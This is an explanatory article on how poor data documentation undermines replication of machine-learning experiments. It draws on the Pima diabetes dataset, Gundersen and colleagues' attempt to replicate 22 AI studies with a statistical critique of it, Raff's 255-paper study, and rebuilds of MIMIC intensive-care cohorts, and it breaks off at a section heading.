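# Data documentation and the replication of machine-learning experiments

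## What must another team know about the data to repeat an experiment?

A machine-learning experiment measures how well a computer program predicts something after training on examples. Researchers gather data, use part of it to fit one or more models, and score the models on the rest. They usually publish a table of scores and a claim based on it, such as that a new method detects a disease more accurately than an older one. A basic check on such a claim is replication, in which an independent team tries to obtain the same results. Replication often fails. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 22 highly cited AI studies and obtained at least some of the original results for only 11. They put much of the blame on poor descriptions of data.

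Data documentation is the written record of which data a study used, what its values mean, and how the researchers selected, processed and divided it. Without that record, two teams can use datasets with the same name and unknowingly run different experiments.

### One experiment, from table to score

A dataset is often a single table. The Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, a common test case in medical machine learning, has 768 rows. Each row describes one woman of Pima heritage, at least 21 years old, living near Phoenix, Arizona. Eight columns, which researchers call features, hold her number of pregnancies, blood glucose, blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index, a score for inherited risk, and age. The ninth column is the label, which the model has to predict. It marks 268 women as diabetic and 500 as not.

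Published descriptions disagree about that label. *Medical-informed machine learning* describes it as a diagnosis of diabetes within five years, which makes the task a forecast. *Pima.tr*, the help page for a version of the data in R's MASS package, describes it as whether the woman is diabetic by World Health Organization criteria, which makes the task a diagnosis. Because the arithmetic is the same either way, a second team could match the published score exactly and still be wrong about what the model predicts. A codebook, the table that gives the meaning of each column and coded value, should settle which description is correct.

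The team also has to pick a copy of the data. Another R package, mlbench, supplies two. One keeps the zeros that stand for unrecorded measurements, and the other marks those values as missing. The package's help page, *PimaIndiansDiabetes* (2024), explains that the index of the repository that once distributed the data listed no missing values, yet some women have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, which is physically impossible. *Medical-informed machine learning* reports that 48.7% of the insulin values and about 30% of the skin-fold values are missing. SCI2S, a repository that offers the same 768 records, nevertheless lists "No" under "Missing values?".

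Preprocessing is every change that researchers make to the data before a model receives it, and studies of this one table deal with the zeros in quite different ways:

- *Copula Adapted Directed Acyclic Graph for Cluster Representation of Biomedical Data* (2026) drops every woman with a zero for skin fold, insulin, blood pressure or body mass index, which leaves 393. Glucose is not on its list.
- *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) keeps all 768, fills each gap with the median of its column, and then caps extreme values.
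- *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fills gaps with means in one setting. In another it leaves them empty and skips the missing features when it computes a prediction.
- *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* fills gaps with one median for the diabetic women and another for the rest. *A Machine Learning Framework for Pathway-Driven Therapeutic Target Discovery in Metabolic Disorders* (2025) also takes the diagnosis into account when it computes medians.

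Another team must also know how the original team split the dataset. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists the three usual parts: a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for checking it repeatedly during training, and a test set for the final evaluation. Ideally, no record belongs to more than one set. Small experiments often skip the validation set, and *Federated Learning Architecture* describes a random split into 90% training and 10% test. Software generates a random split from a starting number called the random seed. The same program repeats the split if given the same seed, but a different seed puts different records in the test set.

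In training, the program adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions fit the training labels reasonably well. The model then predicts a label for each test record, and the researchers compare these with the true labels. Accuracy, the most common test score, is the share of predictions that are correct. A model that predicted "not diabetic" for everyone would be right for 500 of the 768 women, or 65%, so only scores above that are of interest. In a 10% test set of about 77 women, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

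The order of the steps matters as much as the steps themselves. *Common pitfalls*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with 200 records that have 10,000 random features and random labels, so no sound method can do better than a coin toss. If the researcher uses all 200 records to choose the 25 features that best match the labels, and then splits the data into training and test sets, the test accuracy is 0.76. If she splits the data first and chooses features from the training set alone, it is 0.5. The first score is inflated by leakage, which occurs when information reaches the model in training that would not be available in real use.

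Filling gaps with a separate median for each diagnosis carries the same danger more obviously. Nearly half of the women have no insulin value. After the filling, each of them has one of two numbers in that column, depending on her diagnosis, so the diagnosis can be read from the number. A doctor could not fill the gap this way for a new patient, because she does not yet know the diagnosis. A replicator who used ordinary column medians would probably get a lower score and could not tell why unless the original paper described the step.

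*An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* compares results on this dataset, with accuracies ranging from 76.19% to 87.26%. The methods differ too, so it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the data. In a footnote, the paper warns readers to consider the handling of zeros and the splits before comparing results. But its table lists "zero imputation" for most of the studies, which could mean either replacing zeros with other values or filling in missing values with zeros.

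### The facts a replicator needs

*REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, asks for the source of the data, the definition of the outcome, the sample size, the share of missing values, every transformation from the raw form onwards, and the details of the split. Put in the order in which a second team would need them, the facts are these:

1. The source and the version. "Pima Indians Diabetes" names at least the two mlbench tables and the MASS one. A download address may not last either: according to mlbench, the original repository no longer seems to offer the data.
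2. The records included. The diabetes studies work with 768 or 393 women, and MASS supplies 532, because it discards the insulin column before it looks for complete records. The number alone is a useful check, though two different selections can have the same size.
3. The meaning of the columns and labels, including codes such as a zero that stands for "not measured".
4. The preprocessing steps in order, and for each computed quantity (a median, say) the records it came from. Order can matter in places where nobody would think to report it. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, takes the standard dataset of handwritten digits, MNIST, whose makers found each digit's centre of mass and moved the image to the centre. He points out that swapping the two steps might well change the result.
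5. The split, ideally as a list of which records went where. A seed is weaker evidence, because the same seed can give different results on different computing platforms, as Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023) report in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*.
6. The way the researchers computed the score on the test part: which measure, on which records, and whether the figure is one run or an average of several.

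Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that another team needs not only the dataset but also its splits and an account of where the data came from and how the original researchers processed it.

A paper that gives only the name of its dataset can leave many possible experiments to choose from. Suppose a replicator finds two versions of the dataset, three sensible filters for choosing records, three ways to recode the values and four customary splits. If these choices can be combined freely, there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 possible experiments. If the paper also states the version and the split, 3 × 3 = 9 remain.

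The figure is only illustrative. It includes some duplicates, since a team that drops every record with a zero has no zeros left to fill. However, "a random 90/10 split" counts as one option, even though there are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to pick 77 test records out of 768. Many of these experiments would produce nearly the same score. But when a replicator gets a clearly different score, she cannot tell whether the original claim is false or whether she ran a different experiment from the original team.

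### What counts as the same result

How closely the second team must match the first depends on what it is trying to confirm. Gundersen asks for the same conclusion, reached by independent investigators who follow the documentation that the original team shared. He then sorts replications in two ways. One is by the material that the original team shared:

| Type | Text | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
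| R1 Description | yes | no | no |
| R2 Code | yes | yes | no |
| R3 Data (a data-only study) | yes | no | yes |
| R4 Experiment (a code-and-data study) | yes | yes | yes |

Replications can also be classified by the standard of agreement. Gundersen and colleagues give an example using the MNIST digits, on which a 1998 paper reported that a convolutional neural network beat a simpler kind. The paper's data were published but its code was not, so a replication is of type R3.

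The strictest standard, the same outcome, requires the new model to give every test image the same label as the old one did. Nobody can check that here, because the old model's individual answers were not published with the 1998 paper. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of AI studies had published theirs. Under the next standard, the same analysis, the individual answers may differ, but the second team must use the same measure (the error rate) and find that the convolutional network still performs best. Under the loosest standard, the same interpretation, the team may use another measure, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, as long as the conclusion holds.

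How much a team must know about the data depends on whether it wants to compare outcomes or test a conclusion. To compare outcomes, it needs the same test records, so it cannot make the comparison if the original split is unreported. A conclusion about which method is better can hold under a different split or a different treatment of missing values, and if it does, that counts in its favour. Gundersen argues that running the same code on the same data supports a finding only for that code and that data, while variation makes the finding more general. This is a fair objection to requiring every replication to be an exact copy, but a team that varies the data on purpose still needs the original data facts to know what it is changing and to look for the reason if the conclusion fails to hold.

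Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) defines reproducibility as a different team getting the results with the original code and data, and replicability as a different team getting them with different code, different data or both. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, ACM, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge from before the change therefore means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from after it. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of check.

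A team that writes its own code and runs it on the original data is testing replicability in the sense of Raff and colleagues. Its work fits neither of the US National Academies' terms, because they require new data for replicability and the same code for reproducibility. Gundersen does not distinguish between the two words. He uses "reproducibility" to mean replication in the broad sense, in which an independent team tries to get the results again, whatever material it has.

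### Sharing and describing

Whether a study shares its data and how well it describes them are separate questions, and roughly the same is true of its code, though people often treat all four questions as a single one about openness. Anyone can download the diabetes table, but SCI2S wrongly lists it as having no missing values. A researcher who trusts that entry will train a model on records that give some women's blood pressure as zero. The opposite case is common in medicine, where a paper may state precisely which patients it included and how it defined each measurement, while privacy rules keep the records closed. A second team with access to the same hospital database could then rebuild the cohort, the set of patients selected for the study, even though the first team released nothing.

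Code can also document data. If a script deletes every row with a zero in the insulin column, a patient reader can learn which records the study used, perhaps more reliably than from the paper, even if the script has no comments, instructions or version label. Gundersen and colleagues say that sharing code and data is so effective because they document much of the experiment themselves. But if someone cleaned the data by hand before running the script, the code won't show what they changed. Even well-documented code is no use to a team that cannot get it, whereas a good description of closed data can still guide a replication.

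Gundersen's four types classify studies only by what the team shared. A study that shares its data but not its code is type R3, whether it provides a full codebook and a list of its test records or only a download link.

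## What went wrong when 22 highly cited AI studies were repeated?

Gundersen and colleagues ended the abstract of a 2025 conference talk with the sentence "Documenting data is more important than documenting code." They based this on their 22 replication attempts. They noted the problems they met, then looked for the ones that separated failures from successes, and problems with data ranked highest. The tables behind this conclusion are small enough to check by hand, and they make it plausible but far from proved.

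### Choosing and repeating the studies

The team searched the database Scopus for empirical AI papers and took the ten most cited as of January 2018 from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. Their topics range from XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees, to an optimisation method modelled on bee colonies. The papers are unusually highly cited. When Gundersen and colleagues wrote up the work, the least cited of the thirty had just under 300 citations and the median was 1,666.

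Eight papers were excluded at the start because repeating them would have required collecting new data or using special hardware. Of the other 22, seven were code-and-data studies and 15 were data-only studies.

A paper counted as a code-and-data study if its authors had published the method's code for at least one of its experiments. It counted as data-only if they had released only a compiled program rather than readable code. The team also put a paper in the data-only group if repeating the work would have meant rebuilding a complicated series of preprocessing steps or redoing edits the authors had made by hand. The team assumed that a dataset it found online was the right one if the name was identical, or if the paper and the download page referred to the same article.

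Each paper got at most 40 hours of focused work. The research plan by Cappelen and Mølnå, *Reproducibility in AI research*, assigned most of that work to three master's students. When code was available, they ran it and wrote only the missing parts. Otherwise, they programmed the experiment from the description. They did not write to the original authors because they held that the documentation should contain everything needed to repeat the experiment.

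An "experiment" here means one method run on one dataset or mathematical function, so one paper can contain dozens. The students usually started with the first eligible experiment, favored those the paper discussed most, and continued until they ran out of time. In a code-and-data study, only experiments covered by the published code were eligible.

### How the team graded them

Each completed experiment was graded identical if the new output matched the old one, consistent if the output differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion, and a failure otherwise.

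The team based each paper's grade on the results of its experiments. A paper was a success if all the results were identical or consistent, a partial success if some agreed and some failed, and a failure if all failed. If the team completed none of the experiments, the paper had no result.

| | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-and-data studies | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
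| Data-only studies | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 22 |

Gundersen and colleagues then counted partial successes as successes and missing results as failures. By that count, they replicated 6 of the 7 studies that shared both code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%), or 11 of 22 overall.

These grades are more generous than they sound, because in practice only completed experiments counted. The paper gives the percentage of experiments completed for each study, which works out to about 119 of 345 overall. The six successes contain 56 experiments, of which the team completed 20. One success, a 2012 paper by Saad, Bovik and Charrier, had ten experiments. The team completed one, whose result agreed with the original, and stopped because the code for the rest was missing. If "all of the experiments" meant every experiment in the paper, the only remaining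 success would be a data-only study with a single experiment.

The standard for partial success is even looser. The team completed eight of the bee-colony paper's 68 experiments, and only one agreed with the original, but the paper is among the 11 that the team "reproduced to some extent". Gundersen and colleagues argue that different hardware or software can spoil a replication through no fault of the original authors, so even one agreement is evidence of usable documentation. That makes the standard a reasonable test of documentation but a weak test of whether the original conclusions were right.

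The comparison also changes if one counts experiments instead of papers. In the code-and-data studies, 20 of 45 completed experiments agreed with the original (44%), against 41 of 74 in the data-only studies (55%), so the advantage of shared code disappears. This is due to two papers, a code-and-data study in which none of the 24 completed experiments agreed and a data-only study in which 34 of 46 did. Without them, the counts are 20 of 21 for code and data and 7 of 28 for data only. The 86% and 33% therefore depend on counting papers, which is probably the better choice because experiments in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

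All five papers without a result are data-only studies. The team ran out of time on three of them, which is more likely when a team has to write the program itself. For the other two, the team could not work out from the text what to do, and Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge that their own lack of knowledge may have been the reason. Replication succeeded for 5 of the other 10 data-only studies.

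The main table in the December 2024 preprint shows different grades. Its result column has 1 success, 9 partial successes, 7 failures and 5 papers without a result, but Gundersen and colleagues give 6, 5, 6 and 5 in the text of the same preprint. The text is right, because grading every row from its percentages gives the same totals. For instance, the column lists a 2014 paper on classifying hyperspectral images (images that record many wavelengths of light) as a failure, although the percentages in that row show that six of its 16 experiments were completed and all six agreed. The version published by the AAAI conference in 2025 corrects the column.

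The wrong column may be left over from an earlier round of grading. Slides for a February talk (Gundersen, 2020) contain two sets of interim results for the same thirty papers. The first set has 1 success (3%) and 9 partial successes (30%), matching the preprint's column. The second has 6 successes (20%) and 4 partial successes (13%). The published paper has one more partial success and one fewer failure than the second set.

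### Twenty kinds of problem

The team sorted the difficulties it met into 20 types. In the table below, "not replicated" includes failures and papers without a result. The table's counts come from the rounded proportions that Gundersen and colleagues published, and the weights come from a regression explained later. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of a model.

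| | Problem | Studies | Not replicated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Code for the method shared, but not for the experiment | 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| P2 | Code covers only part of the method | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| P3 | Poorly documented code | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| P4 | Experiment setup missing or different from the article | 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| P5 | Unclear which version of the code applies | 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
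| P6 | Code only in compiled form | 2 | 2 | −0.40 |
| P7 | Random seed or generator not given | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| P8 | Ambiguous account of the method | 5 | 3 | −0.28 |
| P9 | Ambiguous account of the experiment | 7 | 5 | −0.27 |
| P10 | Ambiguous account of the implementation | 12 | 7 | −0.15 |
| P11 | Several options for a sub-task, choice not stated | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| P12 | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
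| P13 | Hyperparameters or other settings missing | 6 | 2 | 0.39 |
| P14 | Error in the article | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| P15 | Dataset found online differs from the one specified | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| P16 | Unidentified subset of a dataset | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| P17 | Processed data not shared | 4 | 3 | −0.06 |
| P18 | Split not described | 4 | 4 | −0.82 |
| P19 | Results hard to compare | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| P20 | Necessary hardware or software unavailable | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |

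The most common problem was ambiguous descriptions of the method, the experiment or the implementation (P8 to P10), which make up 24 of the 69 entries. Of those, 15 belong to papers the team could not replicate and 9 to papers it could, so ambiguity was only loosely associated with failure to replicate.

The four data problems (P15 to P18) have fewer entries than the seven code problems (P1 to P7), but they are much more concentrated in papers that the team could not replicate. Those papers account for 13 of the 14 data entries and 3 of the 18 code entries.

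For five of the studies, the replication team found a dataset online that did not match the paper's description (P15). The dataset's maintainers may have added or removed records since the original experiment, or the original team may have misdescribed its own copy. The replicator cannot tell which, and cannot recover the data that produced the published score. Gundersen and colleagues do not describe the five mismatches individually, so it is unclear how large they were.

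One study used only part of a dataset without identifying which part (P16). Four studies processed or enlarged their data but did not share the resulting data (P17). The team tried to repeat the processing, and one of the four was still at least a partial success. This exception suggests that a team can sometimes do without the processed data if it can rebuild the steps, and it is why P17 has a weight close to zero.

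Another four studies did not describe their splits (P18), and the team could not replicate any of the four. It could have made its own splits, but then it would have tested the models on different records than the original studies used.

In their abstract, Gundersen and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter for replication whether code is poorly documented, partly missing or unversioned, as long as the authors share it. Few of the studies had these problems, which the abstract does not make clear. Poorly documented code (P3) occurred in one study, code that covered only part of the method (P2) in one, and unclear versions (P5) in three.

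### What the "true positive rate" and the weights mean

Gundersen and colleagues measure how closely each problem is associated with failed replication using what they call a true positive rate, the share of studies with that problem that they could not replicate. The rate was 1.0 for mismatched datasets (5 of 5 studies) and 0.0 for missing random seeds (0 of 4). Since half of the 22 studies failed to replicate, a problem unrelated to the outcome would have a rate of about 0.5.

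The paper's "true positive rate" is normally called precision. In statistics, the true positive rate is usually the share of all failures that had the warning sign. On that definition, the rate is 45% for mismatched datasets (5 of 11 failures) and 36% for missing splits (4 of 11). A reader who takes "1.0" in the usual sense would think that every failed study had a mismatched dataset, when at least six of the 11 did not.

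A rate of 1.0 also doesn't show how many studies it is based on. The unidentified subset's rate of 1.0 comes from a single study, and a coin toss would produce that result half the time.

The weights come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each problem type gets a variable *x* that is 1 if a study had the problem and 0 if it did not, and the method finds a weight *w* for each:

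log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.20 + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>20</sub>*x*<sub>20</sub>

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the team could replicate the study. A negative weight lowers it. A study with no recorded problems gets 55%. If a study's only problem is a mismatched dataset, the sum on the right is 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80, which corresponds to 31%. A missing split alone gives 35%.

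Gundersen and colleagues single out three weights with absolute values above 0.8, those for mismatched datasets, missing splits and missing random seeds. But the weight for missing seeds is positive. Taken at face value, this means that a study whose only flaw is an unreported seed has a 75% chance of replication, 20 percentage points higher than a study with no flaws. The weight is probably positive because the team could notice a missing seed only in studies where it had code to read, and it replicated nearly all of those studies anyway.

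### How much can 22 studies show?

The regression has 20 weights and a constant, so it fits 21 numbers to 22 studies. In the most favourable case, a formula of this kind could reproduce all but two of the 4,194,304 possible ways to label 22 studies as successes or failures. Actual lists of problems are less varied than that case requires, but the reported accuracy of 0.91 (20 of the 22 studies) is still unsurprising. Gundersen and colleagues used no validation or test set because they had so few studies, so they did not check whether the weights could predict the outcome of a new study.

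When a problem occurs only in failed studies, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best weight for it, because the fit keeps improving as the weight becomes more negative. Mismatched datasets occurred only in failed studies, so their weight of −1.00 must mean that the software penalised large weights or stopped early. The paper mentions neither. A penalty pulls the weights of rare problems closest to zero, which may be why the unidentified subset, seen once and also in a failed study, has a weight of −0.20, while mismatched datasets, seen five times, have −1.00.

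Fisher's exact test suits such small numbers better. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as lopsided as the observed one. Suppose the five mismatched datasets had fallen on the 22 studies at random, 11 of which failed. The chance that all five fall on failures is

11/22 × 10/21 × 9/20 × 8/19 × 7/18 ≈ 0.0175.

Five successes would have been equally unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided value, about 0.035. For the four studies with missing splits, the product of the first four fractions is 0.045, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The four studies with missing seeds have the same p-value in the opposite direction. By this test alone, the evidence that a missing split hurts replication is no stronger than the evidence that a missing seed helps it.

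The same check applies to the main comparison between the two groups of studies. There are 170,544 ways to choose which seven of the 22 studies shared their code. Six of the seven are successes in 5,082 of them, and all seven are in another 330. Together these are 3.2% of the total, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Leaving out the five papers without a result raises the p-value to 0.30.

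Only the mismatched datasets have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the team examined 20 problems, and 20 comparisons will occasionally produce a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 20, to 0.0025. A problem would need to occur in at least eight studies, all of them failures, to get below that. No data problem occurred in more than five, so the study was too small to establish the effect of any one of them, however strong.

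The better argument that data problems matter is that all four are associated with failed replications, which account for 13 of the 14 entries. There is good reason to expect this, since a team with the wrong records is running a different experiment. But one badly documented study can account for several of the 14 entries. The published tables do not show which study had which problem, so readers cannot use them to test whether studies with any data problem failed more often than the rest.

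The team may also have found the data problems because the replications failed. Researchers are more likely to compare a downloaded dataset line by line with the paper's description when their results differ from the original. Because the students accepted datasets largely by name, some of the 11 successes may have used mismatched data that nobody noticed. Gundersen and colleagues do not say that they recorded the problems before they knew the outcomes.

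Gundersen's 2020 slides rank mismatched data fourth among six top causes of failure, behind ambiguous descriptions of the implementation, ambiguous descriptions of the experiment and missing hyperparameters. The six are also the most frequent problems in the published table, in the same order. The emphasis on data came with the later analysis, which ranked problems by how closely they were associated with failure. In that analysis, missing hyperparameters, third on the slides' list of causes, were found mostly in successful replications. Ranking by association with failure is more sensible, but the team chose to do so after it had the results.

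The rates for the two groups are also uncertain because there are so few papers. The 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 97% for the code-and-data studies and 15% to 58% for the data-only studies. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) call their estimate for the whole field highly uncertain because it rests on these figures. Larger samples may become practical as AI takes over the work of replicating studies. *Position* (2026) cites a system of language-model agents that replicates roughly 45% of the cases in a public benchmark.

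### Raff's 255 papers

An earlier and much larger study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), covered 255 papers whose methods Raff had tried to program himself between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he was building. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. A paper passed if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed. Gundersen and colleagues think this rate is probably too high for the field, because Raff chose methods in a fairly narrow area and got better at reproducing them with practice.

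Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful replication. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because he did not use it. Public data made little difference either. He succeeded with 138 of the 213 papers that used at least one public dataset (65%) and 24 of the 41 that used none (59%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, this comparison covers only whether data was available and does not measure how well the authors had described it.

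The two studies reached different conclusions about hyperparameters. Raff succeeded with 72% of the papers that specified them and 38% of those that did not, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of that size. Among the 22 replications, four of the six papers with missing settings were fully or partly replicated, and Gundersen and colleagues concluded that sharing the settings is not associated with success. Raff's result deserves more weight, at least for teams that write their own code.

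Raff also wrote to authors about 50 papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, and with one of the 24 whose authors did not. Gundersen and colleagues misread this as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after contact with the authors. The higher figure covers only the papers whose authors replied. For all 50, the success rate was 46%, presumably lower than 63.5% because Raff wrote mainly about papers that were giving him trouble. Still, he succeeded so much more often when authors replied that some of the 11 failures might well have ended differently if the students had asked which version of a dataset the authors had used.

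Raff did not record why individual attempts failed. Looking back, he blamed unclear notation, missing algorithm steps, omitted mathematical derivations, and missing hyperparameters or similar details. He did not list data among the causes, but he was mostly trying to get algorithms to work, and Gundersen and colleagues point out that it is unclear which data he ran them on.

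## Can a dataset be rebuilt from a paper's description?

Gundersen and colleagues did not report how far their five mismatched datasets were from the papers' descriptions, but other researchers have measured such gaps by rebuilding a dataset from a paper's description and comparing it with what the original team had reported. The most thorough attempt rebuilt datasets of hospital patients. Later attempts rebuilt the training text for a language model and a set of photographs used to test image classifiers.

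### Thirty-eight cohorts from one hospital

MIMIC is a public database of patients from the intensive care units of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds more than 50,000 admissions, and many researchers have used it to train models that predict which patients will die. Each study selects its own cohort from these public records, so a second team should in principle be able to select the same patients.

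In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tested whether they could rebuild datasets from the papers alone. All three had helped to create MIMIC-III, so they probably knew its tables better than an ordinary replicator would. Among 328 studies that used MIMIC, they found 27 that predicted deaths. They added nine from reference lists and dropped eight, leaving 28 studies with 38 experiments. These experiments differ in the patients they include, the hours of data they give the model, or the way they define the outcome. Two of the eight studies were dropped because their selection rules were too complex to rebuild, so the results may understate the difficulty.

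For every experiment, Johnson and colleagues first removed records unsuitable for any such study: children under 15, organ donors, stays of less than four hours, and admissions with no usable measurements. They then applied the paper's own criteria and compared the number of patients, and the share who died, with the published figures. They also trained two standard models on the rebuilt cohort and compared the scores. They did not write to the original authors, because they wanted to know how much a reader could reconstruct from the publication alone. Only three of the 28 papers had open code.

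Johnson and colleagues report that in half of the experiments the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the original, but their tables show this for 17 of 38. Seven of the 38 cohorts matched exactly for reasons unrelated to how well the papers described the selection. Three of these, all from one study, were random samples of 11,648 patients, so the team could draw the same number. The other four were a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition. Of the 31 cohorts that the team had to rebuild from selection rules, 17 (55%) were off by 25% or more, and none matched exactly. These 17 come from only 12 studies, some of which contributed two or three cohorts.

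In 27 of the 31 cases, the rebuilt cohort was too large. The original researchers most likely removed patients under rules they did not report. If the team had only misread some rules, the errors would probably be split more evenly between cohorts that were too large and too small.

Some of the difference comes from the database version. Several of the older studies used MIMIC-II. All its patients are also in MIMIC-III, but the newer version takes admission and discharge times from a different hospital system. The times usually differ by a few hours at most, but that can be enough to move a patient across a 24-hour limit. This might explain a gap of a few per cent, but is unlikely to explain why one cohort is twice the size of another.

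### A cohort that doubled and one that nearly matched

The largest gap between the reported and rebuilt patient counts was for a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues summarize its rules as including adults who had more than six clinical notes with more than 100 words in total. The study reported 10,202 patients, but the same rules produced 21,969 in the rebuild.

An earlier study by Ghassemi's group used the same rules except for the minimum number of notes, and it reported 19,308 patients. If nothing else had changed, the minimum-note rule would have removed about 9,100 patients. In the rebuild, with the same 24-hour window, it removed only 1,473. Perhaps the two teams counted notes over different periods, or one of them counted only certain kinds of note. A published count of the patients left after each filter would have shown which rule caused the discrepancy.

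Johnson and colleagues came closer to reproducing the cohort of a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits. The study reported 10,066 patients, and the reconstruction had 10,696, only 6% more. Johnson and colleagues credit Hug's PhD thesis, which had room to describe the cohort in full. The selection rules were no simpler than in the other studies. They required measurements of four vital signs or blood values, admitted only a patient's first ICU stay, left out two specialised units, and excluded people who were later declared brain-dead or whose doctors had agreed to limit treatment.

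Johnson and colleagues' reconstruction of the Hug and Szolovits dataset is close to the original only in size, although they call it one of their most faithful. Hug and Szolovits reported that 17.0% of their patients died within 30 days of leaving the ICU, compared with 6.35% in the reconstruction, or roughly 1,710 deaths against 680. The reconstruction's 630 extra patients don't explain the difference. Even if all of them survived, removing them would raise its death rate only to 6.7%.

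The two teams probably selected different people rather than counting deaths over different periods. A 2012 study that reused Hug's cohort shows a similar gap for deaths in hospital (12.0% reported, 4.14% rebuilt), and there is little room to interpret that outcome differently. The rule about limits on treatment may explain the gap. Doctors often agree to such limits shortly before an expected death, so a team that removes everyone who ever had one will lose many of the patients who died, while a team that looks only at the start of the stay will keep them. Johnson and colleagues do not investigate the difference, and their tables cannot confirm this guess. Still, the case shows why a matching head count is weak evidence that a cohort is right.

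### An exclusion too obvious to mention

The widest gap in death rates was for the 2014 study by Ghassemi and colleagues. For one version of the experiment, they reported that 3.34% of patients died within a year of leaving hospital. In the rebuilt cohort, 29.75% did.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the original team excluded everyone who died before leaving hospital. Only patients who leave hospital alive can die after discharge, so the team may have thought the rule too obvious to write down. A replicator who overlooks it includes patients who died in the ICU and counts them all as deaths within a year.

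Their tables contain enough information to check this. If a share *h* of the rebuilt cohort died in hospital and a share *t* had died by the end of the follow-up period, then removing the hospital deaths should leave a death rate of

(*t* − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

For the one-year figure, *t* is 0.2975 and *h* is 0.122, which gives 0.20. The table below gives the same calculation for the study's 30-day outcome and for a 2016 study by Grnarova and colleagues, which shows a similar gap.

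| Study and outcome | Reported | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, without hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassemi 2014, 30 days | 3.23% | 16.92% | 5.4% |
| Ghassemi 2014, one year | 3.34% | 29.75% | 20.0% |
| Grnarova 2016, 30 days | 3.70% | 16.36% | 4.4% |
| Grnarova 2016, one year | 12.06% | 24.63% | 13.9% |

The suggestion works well for three of the four rows. One unstated exclusion can turn a death rate of about 4% into 16%, or 12% into 25%. But it explains only ten of the 26 percentage points in the most extreme case. The reported 3.34% is also odd because the same study gives 3.23% for the first 30 days, which would mean that only about 21 of the 19,308 patients died in the following eleven months. There may have been a second unstated rule, or somebody may have miscopied a number, but a reader can't tell from the paper.

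### Which omissions mattered

Many of the papers did not give the minimum stay, which can change the size of a cohort by thousands of patients. When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the 2014 cohort, they found 28,172 patients with a 12-hour window of data and 23,442 with a 24-hour window. The other 4,730 had presumably left the ICU before the longer window closed. Ghassemi and colleagues reported 19,308 patients for both windows, so they may have applied a single, stricter minimum throughout.

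Papers also omitted the minimum age for adult patients (some studies used 15 and others 18) and how researchers handled patients who entered the ICU more than once. A patient with three stays adds three records to the dataset if researchers keep every stay, one if they keep only the first, and none if they exclude patients with repeat stays. Some of the 28 studies kept only the first stay, and others excluded these patients.

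Some of the rules the papers did report were too vague to apply. From "excluded patients missing data", a reader cannot tell which measurements had to be present, or how many. Johnson and colleagues found a requirement such as "at least one heart rate observation" much more useful. Even plain wording can have two meanings in a hospital database. Several studies included only patients in the medical ICU, which could mean patients with a bed in that unit or patients treated by its doctors. These groups differ because, when beds are short, a patient may be placed in one unit but treated by another unit's doctors.

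Small differences in wording can have large effects. Two of the 2016 studies had similar rules. Both included only adult patients, with a minimum stay of 17 hours in the first and 24 hours in the second. The first study reported 9,683 patients and the second 13,923, but when the datasets were rebuilt, the first was larger, with 18,396 patients to the second's 17,545.

### Why the simple models looked so good

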